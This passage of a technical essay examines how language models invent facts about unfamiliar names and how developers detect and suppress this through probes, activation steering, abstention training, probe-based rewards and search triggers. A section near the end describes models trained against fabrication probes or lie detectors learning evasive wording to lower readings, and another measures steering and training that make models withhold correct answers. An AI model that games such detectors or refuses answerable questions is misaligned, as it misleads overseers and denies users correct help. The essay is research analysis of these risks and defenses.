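$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The table applies this formula to published detectors. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and detection rates on balanced data, which together imply the false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Inventions caught | False alarms | Correct warnings if 10% are invented | Correct warnings if 2% are invented |
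|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B, long answers | 72.3% | 10% | 45% | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 75.6% | 23.2% | 27% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where about 77% of the warnings would be correct. That share would be much lower in a system that rarely invents anything. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes the same problem with detectors based on token probabilities or entropy, which tend to flag too many answers. When hallucinations are rare, few of their warnings are right.

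Long answers make false alarms more frequent still. The figures for Obeso and colleagues count entities, not whole answers. If an answer contains 20 correct entities and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$$

In practice, the alarms in one answer won't be independent, but a reader could still see warnings on most correct answers.

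The rate of invention also varies between names. Llama 3 8B was wrong on 95% of the questions about the least popular people in Cheang and colleagues' data. Over 99% of the example detector's warnings about such people would be right, but flagging every answer would already be right 95% of the time. A detector is more useful when correct answers and inventions are mixed, as they are for moderately familiar names.

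Whether a low share of correct warnings is acceptable depends on how the system responds to a warning. If it only runs a web search, catching 18 of 20 inventions may justify 98 unnecessary searches per 1,000 answers. If it withholds every flagged answer, users lose 98 correct answers to avoid those 18 inventions.

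## Suppressing fabrication

Developers can act in three ways on a sign that a model is about to invent an answer. They can steer its activations while it runs, train it beforehand to abstain, or run a search and add the results to the prompt. Each method sometimes interferes with questions the model would have answered correctly, and steering or abstention training can then make the model withhold a correct answer.

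### Detection without control

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the direction that separates unknown names from known ones also makes the model abstain, which would make steering simple. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a probe at the last token of the prompt separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC of 1).

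This result is less impressive than it sounds because the invented names are conspicuous. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to sort 83% of the questions correctly. The names' oddness can't be the whole explanation, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, though that could still reflect familiarity.

The researchers built the detection direction in two ways. One was to take the difference between the mean activations for invented and real entities. The other used the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each token. They averaged the vectors of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average of five confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They built an abstention direction in the same way, contrasting words like "No" and "cannot" with words like "Yes"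 and "is".

The word-based detection direction and the difference in means were both nearly perpendicular to the direction that produces abstention. Their cosine similarities with it were 0.12 (about 83 degrees) and −0.06 (about 93 degrees), respectively.

Steering Gemma along the difference in means made it abstain less and invent more. Steering along the word-based detection direction instead lowered the rate of invention on 100 fake entities from about 70% to 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real ones, so at least one detection direction can also control the model. Galeone and colleagues also amplified an SAE latent for unrecognised names by up to 50 times without changing abstention, although Ferrando and colleagues had raised abstention in the same model with a different latent.

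The 83-degree figure depends partly on the choice of words. "I" is on the cautious or abstaining side of both directions, "The" is on the opposite side of both, and "It" is on different sides. If all the token vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, this overlap would give a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

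which is almost the reported 0.12. Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, so this is only a rough check. But Galeone and colleagues used the same words in four models and treat the similar results, from 0.12 to 0.20, as a sign of a general pattern. The shared words may explain much of that similarity.

### Copying the name

Galeone and colleagues suggest that the warning has little effect on Gemma's output because a tendency to copy the entity's name dominates it. When they converted the last layer's activations into token probabilities, the top token for the question about Norlandia was "Nor", at about 99%, while for real entities it was "The". Removing the detection component left the prediction almost unchanged. The rest of the activations, which they attribute mainly to copying, were typically about 12 times as large as the detection component.

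This ratio is weak evidence for the explanation. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically accounts for about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 1/48, of the activations' length, so the detection component is larger than expected by chance. The imbalance was even greater for real entities, yet Gemma answered the questions about those correctly. It's also unclear how the 99% for "Nor" relates to the final answers, because the researchers list "The" as one of the most frequent first words when Gemma invents something.

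Another experiment fits the explanation somewhat better. When the researchers switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, abstention on fake entities rose from 60% to 75%, and correct answers about real ones fell from 100% to 95%. Attention copies information about the name to the end of the prompt, so copying less of it could have caused the change. But switching off attention also removed everything else it does in those layers.

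### A 15-degree rotation

The researchers then mixed some of the abstention direction into the word-based detection direction. If $d$ is the detection direction and $r_\perp$ is the part of the abstention direction perpendicular to it, a rotation by the angle $\theta$ gives

$$d_\theta = \cos\theta \; d + \sin\theta \; r_\perp$$

At 15 degrees, this is $0.966\,d + 0.259\,r_\perp$, which is still about 68 degrees from the abstention direction. They used a strength of 15, about a fifth of the length of Gemma's activations in the last layers. Ferrando and colleagues used a push about twice as long as the activations. The table shows the results on a separate set of questions.

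| Questions | Number | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names, such as Karvistan | 30 | 40% abstention | 73% abstention |
| Subtler inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 30 | 13% abstention | 60% abstention |
| Well-known facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

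Steering caused one false positive among the 55 real questions (1.8%). At a strength of 10 it caused none, but abstention rose only to 57% and 33% in the two invented groups.

These samples are small. With 30 questions, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 41% and 77%, and one false positive in 55 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Even the subtler inventions include names like Valmora, which many readers would guess are made up. Gemma also answered all the obscure questions correctly without steering, so the test provides little evidence about questions on real people or places when the model doesn't know the answer.

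The benefit of the rotation itself is also unproven. In an earlier trial on 20 fake entities, Gemma abstained on 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated detection direction and 18 with that direction rotated by 15 degrees. The larger test did not include the unrotated direction.

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They compared abstention with a formatting habit that is easy to steer, Gemma's tendency to wrap data in code markers. For this habit too, a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction. The useful difference was that the controlling direction for formatting also detected the habit almost perfectly, whereas the abstention direction separated fake from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

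The angle also didn't determine behaviour in the other models. Llama 3.2 1B had an angle of about 78 degrees but abstained on every fake entity without steering. Steering it in the opposite direction made it invent answers for about 80% of a set of 15 fake entities. Steering raised abstention in Qwen2.5 1.5B from about 40% to 93%, but had little effect on Gemma 2 9B, even though its angle was nearly the same as the 2B version's.

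### Steering with a direction from activations

A steering direction derived from activations can also work as intended. Ardoin and colleagues computed one in Llama 3 8B from questions about real and made-up celebrities, using the activations at the end of the prompt. They first reduced the activations with sparse principal component analysis, which summarises them in a few components with many entries set to zero. They then took the difference between the averages for real and made-up celebrities and converted it back to a full-sized vector.

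The researchers added the steering vector at layer 14 of 32 and tested it on eight categories, including airports, proteins, French words and legal questions. The more strongly they steered the model away from confabulation, the less often it invented answers. For example, the unsteered model listed headaches and numbness among the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist. With steering, it replied that the condition appeared to be fictional.

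Moderate steering left answers about known entities mostly intact in most categories. Extreme steering made the model fail on real entities too, and strong steering also produced incoherent text. The sparse direction caused less incoherence than an ordinary difference-in-means direction. A separate model judged whether each answer was invented, and its judgments matched human labels 95% of the time.

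The choice of examples affects how well such a direction transfers. A classifier trained on the celebrity questions was right on 91.5–99% of the questions in the other seven categories, but one trained on medical questions was close to chance in most of them.

The depth of the edit may explain why this direction worked while the difference in means in Gemma backfired. Ardoin and colleagues steered in the middle of the network, where many later layers could still respond to the edit, whereas Galeone and colleagues worked mainly near the output. A late edit may change little beyond the opening words, as in Kazei's experiments on Qwen. The two studies also used different models and computed the direction differently, so a fair test would vary only the layer.

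Both results could hold even if the model does not use these directions when it abstains on its own. The Gemma latents have only a weak effect at their natural values, which weakens the case that they explain the model's behaviour. But a developer who only wants to reduce fabrication can steer with larger values if the side effects are acceptable.

### The price in correct answers

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback more directly than most studies of steering. It used LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. In the main test, the options included "Unanswerable", which was correct if the image didn't support an answer.

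Researchers strengthened three sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents linked to abstention and weakened three linked to answering while the model read the prompt. A gate made the intervention stronger when the abstention latents were already active, to limit its effect on answerable questions. Correct abstention rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, but correct answers to answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%.

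Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model should decline. If their share is $u$, the gain in correct abstention is $G$ and the loss of correct answers is $C$, steering increases the total number of correct responses when

$$uG > (1-u)C, \quad \text{that is, when } u > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

For the image questions, $G$ is 17.1 points and $C$ is 6.0, so the break-even share is 26%. The formula counts a lost correct answer as no worse than a missed abstention. The table gives this share for several methods, each compared with the unmodified model.

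| Method | Gain in correct abstention | Loss of correct answers | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galeone and colleagues, 15-degree rotation, Gemma 2 2B | 40.0 points | 1.8 points | 4% |
| Hasanov and colleagues, steering, image questions | 17.1 points | 6.0 points | 26% |
| Rejection when the model doubts its own answer, image questions | 15.3 points | 7.1 points | 32% |
| Instruction to abstain, image questions | 60.6 points | 31.4 points | 34% |
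| Hasanov and colleagues, steering, mathematics questions | 17.2 points | 2.1 points | 11% |

Gemma's figure is low partly because its questions were easy. On the images, steering did slightly better than methods that reject an answer after the model has produced it. But the SAE contributed little to this, since steering without one came within half a point on the researchers' combined measure.

The benefit also depended on why a question was unanswerable. Steering helped most when the image or the answer options didn't fit the question. When the only problem was that the correct option was missing, rejecting answers with low token probabilities worked considerably better than steering. The researchers also tested steering on text-only questions with Qwen3.5-2B, another model that accepts images. It improved the balance on mathematics problems but not on questions that required combining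 facts from several passages.

These experiments tested missing or contradictory evidence rather than unfamiliar names. They suggest that no single abstention direction will work equally well for every kind of gap, so a direction that suppresses invented biographies may do little about false premises.

### Training a model to abstain

Steering requires extra computation or editing every time the model runs, while training changes the weights once. A well-known early example is the factuality stage in the post-training of Llama 3. According to the developers' 2024 report, it worked as follows:

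1. They took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write factual questions about them.
2. Llama 3 answered each question several times without the passage.
3. Llama 3 then judged whether the answers were correct, using the passage as a reference, and whether they were informative.
4. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers added a refusal to the training data.

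The refusals therefore matched gaps in the model's own knowledge, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments. The stage didn't eliminate confabulation in the Llama family. In Obeso and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B still attempted most of the hard questions and got most of those wrong.

More recent methods often use reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Too large a reward would make the model withhold good answers. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.9 for abstaining, the model gets a higher average reward by abstaining even on questions that it gets right 80% of the time.

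This kind of training can require little compute for a small model. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B to abstain and then explain what is wrong or missing, and 100 steps of its reinforcement learning take about 20 hours on one A100 GPU.

Abstention that a model learns on one kind of question often doesn't carry over to others. *TIAR* (2026), which presents another reinforcement-learning method, measures how often several models abstain when they should. Most abstained at least 95% of the time on questions whose answers nobody knows, but several abstained less than half the time on questions with false premises. One model abstained on 90.2% of false-premise questions, but only 71.8% of its abstentions there were appropriate, and the rest withheld answers to valid questions.

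*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that learned abstention transfers poorly between subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it. A developer would therefore need to retest abstention after each stage of training, using names and topics absent from the abstention data.

### Probe readings as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer, which is difficult for long texts containing dozens of claims. Wen, Lou and colleagues address this in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* by giving a model detailed feedback on its own writing. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is accurate but expensive.

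In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes instead. They trained Gemma 3 12B on prompts from Obeso and colleagues' collection that ask for long factual answers. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is invented. When the second probe flags a claim, a separate prompt lets the model maintain, retract or correct it.

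Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores are part of the reward. The model therefore learns mainly how to respond to a warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the probes' training data. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

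The complete system reduced invented claims by 58%, but most of this didn't come from training the model to write more accurately:

- **10 points** came from the trained model alone, without any warnings or corrections.
- **35 points** came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate.
- **13 points** came from the net effect of fixing or retracting the flagged claims themselves.

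The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to select one. Giving the original model the same warnings and inserting its corrections into the text already reduced inventions by roughly 31%.

The warnings missed many inventions. With corrections inserted, 85% of the flagged claims were really false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. The model fixed 22% of those it caught and properly retracted another 36%. It therefore dealt with

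$$0.56 \times (0.22 + 0.36) \approx 0.32$$

or about a third of the inventions that still occurred.

The loss of useful content was small by the measures available. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6, so it had not simply learned to say less. Inserting corrections lowered the number to 59.1. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text degenerate.

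Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, so the system could have learned some of Gemini's mistakes. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk, but separate human labels would be a better test of whether fabrications had actually declined by 58%.

### Training a model to evade the detector

Rewarding a model for low readings on a fabrication probe could teach it to fabricate in ways the probe doesn't detect. The model might learn to change its activations while writing the same false claim, or to word the claim in a way that lowers the reading.

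Prasad and colleagues blocked the first possibility by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Let $y$ be the text that the trained model writes, $h_0(y)$ the frozen copy's activations when it reads the text, and $p$ the probe. The probe's contribution to the reward is

$$R(y) = p\big(h_0(y)\big)$$

If the trained model's activations change but its text does not, $R$ stays the same, so training does not reward hiding information from the probe. A reward computed from the trained model's own activations could rise without any change in the text.

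The model could still learn wording that the frozen probe misjudges, but the evidence suggests that this wasn't a major problem in the experiment. The corrections improved during training according to Gemini's assessments as well as the probes' scores. When Gemini compared complete answers for accuracy, specificity and other qualities, it preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so they had not obviously become vaguer.

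The reward probes also worked about equally well on the activations of the trained model and the original. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the same research, takes this as a sign that changing behaviour is easier for a model than changing its representations. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the frozen copy removed the direct incentive to change representations. The paper says more cautiously that further optimisation might lead to evasion.

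*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) shows that the concern is realistic. It describes models that, when trained with a lie detector, learned to use evasive wording and partial truths, which received much lower scores for lying. It recommends accurate detectors and strong pressure to stay close to an honest reference model. Lying differs from confabulation because a liar knows the relevant fact, but a model could exploit gaps in a fabrication probe in much the same way.

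A reward can also fail without deception. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes robot-control models whose SAE features seemed related to success. Selecting actions by these features greatly increased the internal reward but did not make the robots more successful. A probe for fabrication could fail in the same way if it mainly measured how obscure a name was. The model could then improve its score by writing about more famous people, even if it still invented facts about them.

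Developers can check for this by keeping some detectors out of training and comparing their readings with independent fact-checking. Prasad and colleagues did part of this, since the probes that issued warnings played no direct role in the reward. But those probes were trained on the same kind of Gemini labels as the reward probes, so they could miss some of the same fabrications.

### Current commercial models

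Published results for leading models show the same trade-off between abstaining and answering, though they rarely report results for unfamiliar names separately. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks published at release, Anthropic describes hallucination as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6.

The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, is less favourable. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, incorrect answers increased slightly more than correct ones. A more capable model can therefore answer more questions correctly without being better at abstaining when its answer would be wrong.

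Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, presented on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so the September result doesn't describe the newest version. Neither comparison isolates the effect of abstention training, since successive models also differ in other ways.

### Searching when a name looks unknown

A search can supply the missing fact, which steering and abstention training cannot. A program reads the internal signal, runs a search if the signal passes a threshold, and adds the results to the prompt before the model answers. This doesn't require editing the model's weights or activations.

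The threshold can be much lower than for abstention, because a false alarm usually costs only time and money. Let $q$ be the chance that the model's answer would be invented, $V$ the value of a correct answer and $L$ the harm of an invented one. If abstaining has a value of zero, withholding the answer is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{V}{V+L}$$

Now let a search cost $c$ and replace an invented answer with a correct one with probability $s$. Searching is worthwhile when

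$$q > \frac{c}{s(V+L)}$$

For example, suppose $V = L = 1$, $c = 0.02$ and $s = 0.8$. A developer should then withhold an answer only if the risk of invention is above 50%, but should search if the risk is above 1.25%. If $c$ is low enough, searching for every factual question may be simpler than using a detector. Developers should therefore compare an internal trigger with constant searching and with letting the model decide when to search.

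A trigger based on familiarity would miss fabrications about well-known names, probably including the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly attributed to Karpathy. A probe for false claims could catch some of these cases, but it would have to monitor the answer as the model writes it.

Searching can also return the wrong material. Results may concern another person with the same name, come from fabricated records such as the papers credited to Elena Vasquez on Zenodo, or be genuine but lack the answer.

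Checking the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer again after the search could reduce this problem. Kadavath and colleagues found that including a relevant article in the prompt greatly raised this estimate. If the estimate stays low after a search, the program could try another query or tell the model to abstain. No search can find a true biography of a made-up person like Orson Kovacs, so the model must still be able to decline.
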